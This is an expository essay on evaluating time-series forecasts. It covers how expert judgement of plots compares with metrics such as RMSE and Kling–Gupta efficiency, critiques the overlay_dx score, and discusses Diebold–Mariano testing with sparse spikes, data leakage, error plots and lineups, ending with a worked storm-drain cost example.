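John Ewen designed the elastic-band distance to imitate the way people match two curves by eye, but on high flows it agreed with the experts no better than RMSE did. On low flows, RMSE was hardly better than guessing. A coin toss between the two models would have matched 37% of the experts' low-flow answers, because they called the simulations equivalent in 26% of them.

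The logarithmic axis on the low-flow plots may explain why percentage error agreed so well with the experts there. On that axis, equal vertical gaps represent equal percentage errors. The experts may have been judging the visible gaps, so a linear axis might have led them to different choices.

These match rates are approximate. Crochemore counted two simulations as equivalent when their scores were close enough, and chose each criterion's cutoff to give the best match with the experts. The Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency always ranks two simulations of the same river as RMSE does, yet it matched only 53.1% of the high-flow answers, six points fewer than RMSE. That gap must come from how ties were counted for each criterion. The order of the criteria changed in the final analysis, but the ten best were about equally good, and few matched more than 60% of the answers.

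The team concluded that none of the 60 criteria could fully replace expert judgement. But no criterion could have matched all 150 experts, because the experts disagreed with each other. So we can't tell from a low match rate whether the experts used information that the criteria lacked or were just inconsistent.

The experts' ratings also matched the scores only loosely. On low flows, a Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency of 0.75 was within the typical range for every rating from "very poor" to "very good". Ratings and scores agreed better on high flows, where the typical range was 0.3 to 0.65 for simulations rated "poor" or "very poor" and 0.65 to 0.85 for those rated "good" or "very good".

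Crochemore also asked the experts what they looked for, and almost 100 of the 150 said that on high flows it was very important for the simulation to match the slope of the observed curve as the river rose. This is a sensible criterion for a flood model, but it directs attention to the steepest part of the plot, where people tend to underestimate vertical errors.

### 622 experts and 13 models

*In Defense of Metrics* (Gauch, Kratzert and colleagues, 2023) reports a much larger survey, run to find out whether experts use information that a whole set of metrics lacks. Its 622 participants, two-thirds of them academics, made 14,586 comparisons. Each plot showed two years of observed flow from one of 141 river basins around the Great Lakes, with simulations by two of 13 models, which were not named. Participants could prefer either model or call them equally good or equally bad.

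When participants judged the overall match, the clear winner was a neural network, an LSTM, which won 87% of the comparisons that had a winner. The next-best model won 68%. The LSTM also had the highest median Kling–Gupta efficiency, 0.82. (Three of the study's authors had built it, which is a good reason to have left the names off.)

Ranking the models by expert votes and by Kling–Gupta efficiency put the same models far behind, but ordered the close competitors differently. Across all 13 models, the two rankings had a correlation of about 0.88, but much of this came from large differences between groups of models. Five models that their developers had fitted to whole regions had efficiencies between 0.45 and 0.62, and the experts disliked all of them. Seven models fitted to each river separately had efficiencies between 0.74 and 0.79, and among these the correlation between the rankings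 was only about 0.2. GR4J, a simple model with the lowest efficiency of the seven, came second among them in the vote.

Individual answers were much less consistent than the overall ranking. In a second phase, Gauch and colleagues collected several answers to the same comparisons and checked how often those answers agreed. They also trained two programs to predict the answers given in the main phase. One was a random forest, which combines many decision trees, and its only inputs were 14 metrics for each simulation. The other was a neural network that took the observed and simulated flows as input.

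| Predictor of an expert's answer | Correct |
|---|---|
| Another expert | 43% |
| Majority vote of the other experts | 51% |
| Random forest using metrics | 51% |
| Neural network using the flows | 50% |

Two experts answering at random, but choosing each of the four answers as often as the real experts did, would have agreed about 29% of the time. The random forest predicted 51% of the experts' answers correctly, compared with 34% for always giving the most common answer. The forest was far better at predicting winners than ties. It identified 74% of the cases in which an expert preferred the second model, but only 4% of those in which an expert called the two equally good.

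Another check used sets of three comparisons. If experts preferred model B to model A and model C to model B, they should also have preferred C to A. Of 2,507 such sets, 66% were consistent, compared with 48% expected from random answers. The test was strict because it counted a set as inconsistent if experts reported no difference between A and B or between B and C, but did report one between A and C, even though two differences too small to notice can add up to a noticeable one. The three answers could also come from different experts, so the test doesn't measure how often individual experts contradicted themselves.

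The comparison between the two programs is the main evidence for metrics. All 14 metrics can be computed from the flows, so the neural network had at least as much information as the random forest. If experts consistently responded to something the metrics missed, the network could have learned it and predicted their answers better. It did no better than the random forest, and three other types of neural network did slightly worse. Gauch and colleagues conclude that metrics are enough to predict the experts' opinion where the experts agree.

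The evidence for that conclusion is indirect, because the 51% includes comparisons on which the experts disagreed. A direct test would measure the random forest's accuracy only on comparisons where several experts had given the same answer. The majority vote is not a firm upper limit, since a larger panel might predict better. The network may also have missed something that experts do see, because it had to learn from noisy answers what to look for in two years of daily flows, while the random forest received 14 ready-made summaries.

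Even so, the result suggests that experts either don't see much more than metrics measure or rarely agree on what it is. The result also applies to a set of metrics, not to RMSE alone. The Kling–Gupta efficiency was the most useful for predicting choices about overall and high flows, and the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency of the logarithm of the flow was the most useful for low flows.

### Agreement does not establish usefulness

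Neither survey asked which simulation would have led to better flood warnings or reservoir decisions. High peaks strongly influence both expert ratings and metric scores, so the two can agree even when both miss the same fault. Their agreement shows that a metric is a reasonable substitute for an expert's opinion of a plot, but that opinion may be wrong.

The surveys also used simulations, not forecasts. The models calculated flow from rainfall and other weather data, without receiving each new flow measurement. The options did not include a persistence forecast.

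A persistence forecast would probably have done very well if it had been included. On a two-year plot 1,000 pixels wide, its one-day delay is only 1.4 pixels, so it would look almost perfect. It would also score well on metrics. If flows on neighbouring days have a correlation of 0.95, its Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency is about 0.90. Expert judgement would then have matched the metrics, even though persistence never predicts a flood before the river rises.

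*VisCodeBench* (2026), a benchmark for programs that turn written requests into charts, reports a similar mix of broad agreement and missed detail in a smaller test on ordinary charts. Two experts rated how closely the data in 200 charts matched reference charts, and both experts' ratings were positively correlated with an automatic score based on the plotted values. The paper says that people notice the overall trend, the shape and the dominant series, but can't make out small deviations along a long line. A persistence forecast can match all three features and still have no skill.

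### The case for looking

Gauch and colleagues would keep visual inspection as a "sanity check". This is useful because some of the worst faults in a forecast are easy to see in a plot but hard to identify from a single score.

Suppose a temperature rises and falls in a smooth daily wave between 15 and 25 degrees. The following three forecasts all have an RMSE of 1.83 degrees:

- One has the right shape but is always 1.83 degrees too high.
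- One would be perfect, but its clock is two hours wrong because one program recorded local summer time and the other universal time.
- One is perfect for nine-tenths of the record, then 5.8 degrees too high after someone turns the heating down.

The first forecast needs a constant subtracted, the second needs its timestamps corrected, and the third needs information about the heating. Unlike the RMSE, a plot of a few days around each fault shows which remedy is needed.

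A unit error is easier to detect from a score but still hard to diagnose. If the forecast is in Fahrenheit and the sensor reports Celsius, the RMSE is about 48 degrees. Something is clearly wrong, but a very bad model could produce the same score. On a plot, the forecast rises and falls at the right times but is far too high and swings 1.8 times as widely, which suggests a unit error.

An evaluator could find these faults with other metrics. The mean error reveals a constant offset, and comparing the forecast with earlier and later true values reveals a clock error. But the evaluator has to suspect a fault before choosing the metric that would reveal it. The best argument for plots is that they can expose a fault nobody thought to test for.

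In 1973 the statistician Francis Anscombe published four small datasets, now known as Anscombe's quartet, that look very different when plotted. Each has 11 points, all four have almost exactly the same averages, variances, correlation and best-fitting line, and the line's RMSE is 1.12 in each. The first dataset is a noisy straight line, the second is a smooth curve, and the third is an exact straight line apart from a single outlier. In the fourth, ten points share the same horizontal position, and the other point alone determines the slope. Only the first suits the straight-line model that the statistics seem to support.

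*A Visualization for Comparative Analysis of Regression Models* (2026) describes models with similar MAE and RMSE but opposite error distributions. This is possible because both metrics ignore the sign of an error. The paper proposes plotting the errors, but reading such a plot is a different task from judging how close two curves look.

This use of plots is compatible with the experts' inconsistency in the surveys. They disagreed when choosing between simulations that were often similar. A forecast with the wrong units or the wrong timestamps produces a much larger visible difference, provided the chart covers a short enough period.

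### Turning the overlay into a score

Ngo and colleagues tried to combine the two methods in overlay_dx, a score based on how much of the forecast lies close to the true curve. They presented it at a conference in 2025 and released the current paper in September 2026. The calculation has four steps:

1. Find the range of the true values, from lowest to highest, and divide it by two. Call the result H.
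2. Draw a band around the true curve that extends H above and below it, and count the share of forecasts inside.
3. Narrow the band in small steps and count again each time.
4. Plot the shares against the width of the band, then divide the area under this curve by the largest area possible.

The example in Smile-SA's *overlay_dx reference implementation*, which accompanies the paper, narrows the band from 100% of H to 0.1% in steps of 0.1 percentage points. A perfect forecast scores almost exactly 1.

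There is a shorter way to get the same result. A forecast with an error of size |e| is inside the band whenever the band extends at least that far from the truth. It therefore contributes 1 − |e|/H to the score if the error is smaller than H, and nothing if it is larger. Averaging over all the forecasts gives

overlay_dx ≈ 1 − (1/n) Σ min(|eᵢ|, H) / H

The score is therefore 1 minus MAE/H, with each absolute error capped at H before averaging. Reordering the errors leaves the score unchanged, so overlay_dx doesn't capture the timing of predictions, a failing that Ngo and colleagues criticize in traditional metrics.

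Their results fit the formula. They tested eight forecasting methods on three real datasets, without including persistence.

| Dataset | Best method on overlay_dx | Score | Rank on MAE | Rank on RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air pollution in Beijing | Extra Trees | 0.952 | 1 | 1 |
| Transformer temperature | Random forest | 0.674 | 1 | 1 |
| Electricity consumption | ARIMA | 0.847 | 1 | 6 |

On each dataset, overlay_dx ranks all eight methods in the same order as MAE, apart from ties caused by rounding. On electricity consumption, overlay_dx therefore favours ARIMA, although five other methods have a lower RMSE.

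Ngo and colleagues also compared the metrics on simulated series, where overlay_dx correlated at only −0.50 to −0.62 with MAE, MSE and RMSE. They took this as evidence that overlay_dx captures different aspects of performance. But the series varied from a constant to exponential growth, and overlay_dx divides by the range while MAE, MSE and RMSE don't. Differences in scale alone could weaken the correlations.

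Dividing by the range can also make large differences look small. On the pollution data, ARIMA's MAE of 62 was 2.7 times Extra Trees' MAE of 23, but their scores were 0.874 and 0.952. These scores imply that the range, H, was about 490. A few extreme readings probably set the range, and they compress the scores just as they compress the vertical axis of a plot. In the earlier example of a sensor with a single spike of 1,000, the forecast that misses by half the sensor's normal range everywhere else still scores 0.99.

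### The score on a mostly-zero series

The series of twenty readings is 10 at times 6 and 14 and 0 at all other times. Its range is 10, so H is 5, and any error larger than 5 counts as 5.

| Forecast | RMSE | MAE | overlay_dx |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spikes of 5 at the right times | 1.58 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 5 at times 5, 6, 13 and 14 | 2.24 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Always 1 | 3.00 | 1.80 | 0.72 |
| Always 0 | 3.16 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
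| Spikes of 5, one step late | 3.54 | 1.50 | 0.80 |
| Spikes of 10, one step late | 4.47 | 2.00 | 0.80 |

The all-zero forecast ties for first place with one that predicts both spikes at the right time but at half their height. They tie because the all-zero forecast's error of 10 at each spike counts as only 5, while the half-height forecast's error of 5 counts in full. A correctly timed spike therefore has to be more than half the true height to improve the score.

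The forecast of 5 at times 5, 6, 13 and 14 contains information about when the sensor will read 10, but it scores 0.80, below the constant forecast of zero. The constant forecast of 1, the mean of the readings, scores lowest because it is slightly wrong at the eighteen times when the sensor reads zero.

More generally, if a share p of the readings are spikes of equal height and the rest are zero, the all-zero forecast scores 1 − p. With one spike per hundred readings, it would score 0.99, which most people would consider excellent. If the test period contains no spikes, the range is zero and the program uses a band of one unit on either side of the truth. The score then depends on the data's units, and changing them can turn a perfect score into zero.

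On slowly changing series, overlay_dx has the same problem described earlier for R². On a smooth daily wave, one-step persistence gets an overlay_dx of 0.83 with hourly readings and 0.99 with readings every five minutes. A high overlay_dx therefore needs to be compared with a baseline as much as a low RMSE does.

The curve behind the score is more useful than the score, because an engineer who can tolerate an error of 2 degrees can read from it how often each model stays within that limit. Bi and Bennett (2003), in *Regression Error Characteristic Curves*, had already proposed plotting the share of predictions within each tolerance, and showed that the area above the curve estimates the average error. As a baseline, they drew the curve for a constant forecast of the training mean on the same chart, and extended the horizontal axis to that forecast's largest error. Persistence would be a harder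 baseline to beat on many time series.

If the training mean is also 1, Bi and Bennett's axis runs to 9 on the twenty readings. Averaging the shares over that longer axis breaks the tie, and the half-height spikes score 0.94 while the all-zero forecast scores 0.90. The constant forecast of 1 scores only 0.80, because a score built on absolute errors still favours the median, which is zero here.

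## Plots and tests that give stronger evidence

Two forecasts nearly always differ in RMSE, even when neither method is better. To check whether the difference could be due to chance, forecasters often use a test that the economists Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano published in 1995.

### The Diebold–Mariano test

The test starts with the difference in squared error at each step:

dₜ = (error of the baseline)² − (error of the model)²

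The average of these differences, d̄, is the baseline's MSE minus the model's, so it is positive if the model did better. The test divides it by its standard error:

DM = d̄ / (σ / √n)

Here n is the number of steps and σ is the long-run standard deviation of the differences. If the two forecasts are equally accurate in the long run and there is enough data, DM roughly follows a standard normal distribution, so it falls outside ±1.96 about 5% of the time.

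Suppose the average difference is 0.3, σ is 4 and there are 400 steps. The standard error is 4/20, or 0.2, so DM is 1.5. Two equally accurate forecasts would produce a value at least that far from zero about 13% of the time (p = 0.13), so the model's lower RMSE could easily be luck. With the same average difference and σ, DM would reach 1.96 after about 680 steps.

The long-run standard deviation allows for correlation over time. Errors close together tend to be alike, so 400 steps contain less information than 400 separate experiments. The formula is

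σ² = γ₀ + 2(γ₁ + γ₂ + γ₃ + …)

where γ₀ is the ordinary variance of the differences and γₖ is the covariance between differences k steps apart. If the ordinary standard deviation in the example were 2.5, someone who ignored the correlation would get a DM of 2.4 and a p-value of 0.016, and would wrongly call the result significant. Forecasts several steps ahead especially need the correction, because forecasts from neighbouring origins miss the same surprises.

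Harvey, Leybourne and Zu show that the test can also lose power, and so miss real differences, when the gap in accuracy changes over time. If a model is much better in winter and slightly worse in summer, the swing between seasons inflates the estimate of σ and makes DM smaller.

A statistically significant difference can be too small to be useful. With a million steps and the same σ, an average difference of 0.01 gives a DM of 2.5. As Hewamalage and colleagues point out, the test compares only two forecasts, so testing many models requires a stricter threshold. In 20 independent tests of models that are no better or worse than the baseline, there is a 64% chance that at least one p-value falls below 0.05. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which lowers it to 0.0025 here.

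### Why spikes weaken the test

Suppose a model and a baseline have the same errors everywhere except at k isolated spikes, where the model's squared error is always lower by an amount D. In a long test set,

DM ≈ kD / √(kD²) = √k

The number of quiet readings cancels out, so with five spikes DM is about 2.24 (p = 0.025) whether the test set has a thousand readings or a million. If the model instead does worse by D at one of the five spikes, DM falls to 1.34 (p = 0.18).

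Even the p-value of 0.025 is too low, because the normal distribution is a poor approximation with so few spikes. If the two forecasts were equally likely to do better at each spike, one or the other would do better at all five 6% of the time. A test set with five spikes therefore provides only about five pieces of evidence about spikes, and doing better at all of them is barely convincing.

*Comparing tail forecasts* (Coelho, 2026) proves a related result for forecasts of extremes, such as intervals that should contain 99% of readings. When a reading falls inside both forecasters' intervals, the difference between their scores depends only on the interval widths, which are known in advance. Only readings outside at least one interval add evidence, so ten thousand steps provide little more than a hundred useful cases. Every reading affects RMSE, but the quiet readings still give no evidence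 of how well a model forecasts spikes.

Coelho finds that when extremes are scarce, the Diebold–Mariano test tends to favour the less cautious forecaster, whichever one is better. The same can happen with squared error. In the earlier series, where one reading in ten is 10 and the rest are zero, a constant forecast of 1 has a lower expected MSE than a constant forecast of zero. But if spikes occur independently, a test period of twenty readings has a 12% chance of containing none. The zero forecast's squared error is then lower by exactly 1 at every step. Because this difference never varies, the test overwhelmingly favours the zero forecast, even though its expected MSE is higher.

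Coelho checked this on risk forecasts for seven stock indices, in 250-day windows that should each contain about six extreme losses. Of the significant results that favoured the less cautious model, 18.4% contradicted the ranking on the remaining days, compared with 6.9% of those that favoured the more cautious model. A bootstrap version of the test, which estimates the statistic's spread by resampling the data, largely avoided the problem in simulations.

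The usual theory behind the test can also fail when some errors are very large. Frederiksen, Matsui and Pedersen (2026), in *Heavy Tails and Predictive Ability Testing*, describe extremes by a tail index κ, where the chance of a value larger than x shrinks roughly as 1/x^κ. Squaring the errors halves their index. If the differences in squared error have an index below 2, their variance is infinite and the theory fails.

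In their simulations, two equally accurate forecasts should have produced a significant result 5% of the time. When 90% of the extreme differences had the same sign, the actual rate was 16% to 18% with an index of 1.5 and about 71% with an index of 1.1. Increasing the data from 1,000 to 100,000 steps hardly helped. When extremes were equally likely in either direction, the rate stayed between 3% and 8%.

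Frederiksen and colleagues recommend subsampling, which recomputes the statistic on many shorter stretches of the series to see how much it varies. This cut the error rate to 5–8% with an index of 1.5, but with an index of 1.1 the rate was still 50% for 1,000 steps and 15% for 100,000.

If a sensor has a maximum reading and the forecasts are bounded too, the forecast errors can't have infinite variance. But the shortage of evidence remains, because Coelho's minimum number of extremes for a comparison also applies to bounded values.

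A simpler check is to leave out one spike at a time and see whether the ranking changes. *The Abuse of Popular Performance Metrics in Hydrologic Modeling* (2021) found that a few data points can heavily influence the scores of river-flow models, and called for researchers to report how uncertain those scores are. The accompanying software, *Bootstrap Analyses of Sampling Uncertainty in Goodness-of-Fit Statistics*, estimates this uncertainty with the bootstrap and the jackknife, which recalculates a score with part of the data left out.

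### Data leakage

A significance test doesn't help if there is data leakage, meaning that the model uses information that would not be available when it makes a real forecast.

Smoothing can easily leak future readings into a model's inputs. A centred three-point average replaces each reading with the mean of that reading and its two neighbours, so the smoothed value at the forecast origin t is (yₜ₋₁ + yₜ + yₜ₊₁)/3. A model that also has the raw readings can multiply this by 3, subtract yₜ₋₁ and yₜ, and get the next reading exactly.

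Normalising the whole series can leak information too. If the highest reading is 20 in the training data and 100 in the test data, dividing everything by 100 leaves no training value above 0.2, which reveals that a much larger spike is coming. Calculating the average, range or any other scaling factor from the training data alone prevents this.

In the earlier random-walk experiment by Hewamalage and colleagues, the leak came from applying empirical mode decomposition to the whole series at the start. The p-values below are from Wilcoxon signed-rank tests, which use the ranks of the differences to compare each version of the method with persistence.

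| Forecast | RMSE | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence | 3.46 | – |
| Decomposition repeated at each origin | 5.65 | 0.000002 |
| Decomposition of the whole series at the start | 3.12 | 0.067 |

Leakage can also occur when a model uses data that arrive too late for the people who need the forecast. Hewamalage and colleagues give the example of a one-day-ahead model that uses summary statistics for the whole of today. It can't run until midnight, so for people who work from nine to five it is really a same-day forecast. *Hidden Leaks in Time Series Forecasting* (2025) describes the common mistake of cutting a series into overlapping windows before dividing them into training and test data, which can put values from the test period into the training windows.

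Leakage is harder to rule out with pretrained models, because their training data may have included the test series. *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) examined a benchmark that accidentally included three such datasets. It reports an MSE advantage of 47% to 184% for the pretrained models on those datasets, compared with 0.3% to 14% for the best pretrained model on the others. (An error can't be 184% lower than another, so the larger figures presumably mean the rivals' errors were that much higher.) The datasets also differ in other ways, so leakage may not explain the whole gap.

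*fev-bench* (2025), a forecasting benchmark, describes two ways to avoid this. The organisers can keep the test data secret, but then researchers can't see where their models fail. Or they can collect forecasts before the true values exist, which may mean waiting months for the results.

Someone evaluating a single model can check their code for leaks of future data by replacing every reading after the forecast origin with arbitrary values and rerunning everything, including the smoothing and scaling. The forecast should not change. This check won't detect test data in the model's pretraining, and the best remedy for that is to test on new readings.

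### Plotting the errors

The simplest improvement on an overlay plot is to plot the errors over time, around a horizontal line at zero. A 5-degree error then has the same height whether the true curve is steep or flat. A run of errors on one side of zero shows that the forecast was too high or too low for a while, and a sudden change in the errors may mean that a sensor was moved or the operating routine changed.

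To compare two forecasts, the evaluator can plot the running total of the difference in squared error:

Cₜ = d₁ + d₂ + … + dₜ

The line rises when the model's squared error is smaller than the baseline's and falls when it is larger. Its final height divided by n is the baseline's MSE minus the model's.

Goyal and Welch (2002), in *Predicting the Equity Premium With Dividend Ratios*, tested whether dividends help to forecast yearly stock-market returns. On new data, forecasts based on dividend ratios did not beat the historical average, and whatever predictive power remained came from two years, 1974 and 1975. In a running total, an advantage confined to two years appears as a brief jump, while a steady advantage appears as a steady climb. Kellard and Papadimitriou (2026), in *A Graphical Procedure for Equity Premium and Stock Return Prediction*, report that researchers have used Goyal and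 Welch's plot extensively.

Suppose the baseline always forecasts 0 and the model always forecasts 1 on the twenty readings with spikes of 10 at times 6 and 14. The line, which plots the running total of the baseline's squared error minus the model's, falls by 1 at each quiet step and jumps by 19 at each spike, ending at 20. With only one spike it would have ended at 0, so the model's whole advantage depends on the second spike. The RMSEs, 3.00 for the model and 3.16 for the baseline, don't show this.

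A running total can also mislead, because it wanders like a random walk and can seem to have trends even when two forecasts are equally accurate. Its typical distance from zero after n steps is then σ√n. In the Diebold–Mariano example, the total ends at 0.3 × 400 = 120, while chance alone would typically take it 80 away from zero. The ratio is 1.5, the same as the DM statistic, so the test and the plot are best used together.

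A plot of RMSE against the horizon shows how far ahead a model is useful. It should include the baseline, since a model may be much better than the baseline one step ahead but no better ten steps ahead. The plot can also expose leakage. On a random walk, the RMSE of a persistence forecast grows with the square root of the horizon, so it is four times as large at 16 steps as at one. If a model's RMSE hardly grows on such a series, the model has probably used future values.

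The evaluator can also make a scatter plot of changes from the last known value, with the predicted change on the horizontal axis and the true change on the vertical axis. A perfect forecast puts every point on the diagonal, while persistence puts them all on the vertical line where the predicted change is zero. A missed spike appears far above or below the centre, and a false alarm appears far to one side. A timing error produces both, so joining consecutive points or labelling them with their times helps the evaluator recognise it.

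### Choosing windows for an overlay

Overlay plots are still useful for finding faults, and two changes make them fairer. They should include the persistence forecast from the same origins and over the same horizon, so that readers can see how much of the match comes from copying the last value. Each window should be short enough for a one-step delay to be visible.

The author should choose which windows to plot by a stated rule. For example, the author can divide the test period into equal windows, rank them by the model's RMSE, and show the best, the median and the worst. A reader then sees the range of results, and the author can't pick a flattering example.

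On a spiky series, the best and median windows chosen by this rule may contain no spikes. If the test set has only five spikes, the author can show all five, but plots of true spikes alone would hide false alarms. To cover both, the author can show every window in which either the forecast or the true value crosses a set threshold, or a random sample of those windows if there are too many.

### The lineup

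A lineup turns looking at plots into a statistical test. *Statistical inference for exploratory data analysis and model diagnostics* (Buja, Cook and colleagues, 2009) takes the idea from police identity parades. A computer makes 19 decoy plots from data without the pattern of interest and puts the real plot among them at a random position. A viewer who has not seen the real plot picks the one that looks most different. If the real data also lack the pattern, the viewer has a 1 in 20 chance of picking the real plot, so a correct choice has a p-value of 0.05.

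More viewers can provide stronger evidence. If three out of five pick the real plot, the probability of at least that many doing so by luck is about 0.1%, assuming they choose independently. But if the real data happen to look odd by chance, several viewers could pick that plot for the same reason.

In one example, Buja and colleagues used daily returns on shares in the bank HSBC. They shuffled the order of the days to make seven decoys, so a random guess had a 1 in 8 chance of being right. They expected viewers to struggle to find the real series for 2005, a calm year. The real series for 1998 to 2005 should stand out because it has two bursts of large price movements, which shuffling scatters across the chart.

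A lineup for forecasts would need decoys that show how the plot would look if the model had no skill at predicting changes from the last known value. One way to make them is to subtract the last known value from each forecast, shuffle these predicted changes among the forecast origins, and add the last known values back. Viewers would see 20 overlay plots with the same true curve and pick the one whose forecast matches it best. If the real forecast looks accurate only because it stays near the last known value, the decoys should look just as good.

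Shuffling would also remove any pattern in the predicted changes, so viewers might recognise the real forecast because it is smoother. Shifting the whole sequence of changes by a random number of steps, with the end wrapped around to the beginning, would preserve most of that pattern. Buja and colleagues' examples include stock returns and the errors of a house-price model, but not forecasts drawn over true values. There seems to be no published lineup of that kind. A Diebold–Mariano test against persistence would be an easier way to measure skill, but a lineup could be more useful for finding a pattern that no metric was designed to detect.

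### A complete evaluation of a spiky sensor

In this invented example, an hourly sensor measures how far the water in a storm drain has risen above a safe level. It nearly always reads zero. A pump can prevent flooding, but preparing it takes two hours and costs $100. A spike that arrives when the pump is not ready causes $1,000 of damage.

These costs determine what to forecast. Preparing the pump is worthwhile if the chance of a spike two hours from now is above 10%, because 10% of $1,000 is $100. The operator therefore needs a probabilistic forecast two hours ahead, and the natural score is the total cost of the decisions it leads to. RMSE would be a poor main score because the height of a spike doesn't affect these costs. If the operator also had to decide how much water to pump, forecasts of the mean level and their RMSE would be relevant.

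Before looking at any forecasts, the evaluator checks the maintenance log and excludes hours when the sensor was broken. The evaluator then sets aside the final year as test data, calculates all scaling factors from earlier years, and runs the check that replaces future readings with nonsense. The model makes a new forecast every hour, using only data that would have arrived by then.

The test year contains 24 spikes, each lasting an hour. The evaluator compares the model with three baselines: never preparing the pump, preparing it when the level is already high (persistence), and preparing it after heavy rain.

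| Method | Times prepared | Spikes caught | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 0 | $24,000 |
| Persistence | 24 | 0 | $26,400 |
| After heavy rain | 70 | 10 | $21,000 |
| Model | 90 | 15 | $18,000 |

Persistence costs the most, although its forecasts would look almost identical to the true curve on a plot of the whole year. The model costs $3,000 less than the rain rule, which is the strongest baseline.

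To test that saving, the evaluator uses the difference in cost at each hour instead of the difference in squared error. The model caught seven spikes that the rain rule missed, and missed two that the rule caught. Each of these nine changes the cost by $900. The model also made 45 false alarms that the rule avoided and avoided 30 that the rule made, at $100 each. If the hours are treated as independent, the statistic is

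DM ≈ 3,000 / √(9 × 900² + 75 × 100²) = 1.06

which gives a p-value of 0.29. The test year has 8,760 hours, but nine of them account for 91% of the sum under the square root.

The evaluator then plots the running total of the savings and finds a jump of $2,700 in one weekend, when a single storm caused three of the seven extra spikes that the model caught. Without that weekend, the model would have saved only $300 all year. Counting the three storm spikes as one event lowers DM to 0.84 and raises the p-value to 0.40.

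Next, the evaluator draws overlay plots of all 24 spikes and a random sample of the model's 75 false alarms, with the rain rule's decisions marked on each. The plots may show why the model fails, for instance because it reacts too late to short storms. Repeating the cost calculation for a one-hour horizon would show whether a faster-starting pump is worth buying.

If the model costs nothing extra to run, the operator can reasonably use it, because the best estimate is still that it saves money. If it costs $2,000 a year, the evidence is too weak to justify paying for it yet. At the same rate of savings, DM would reach 1.96 only after five or six years of data from this drain. Testing the model on drains in other towns, where different storms cause the spikes, could provide strong enough evidence sooner.
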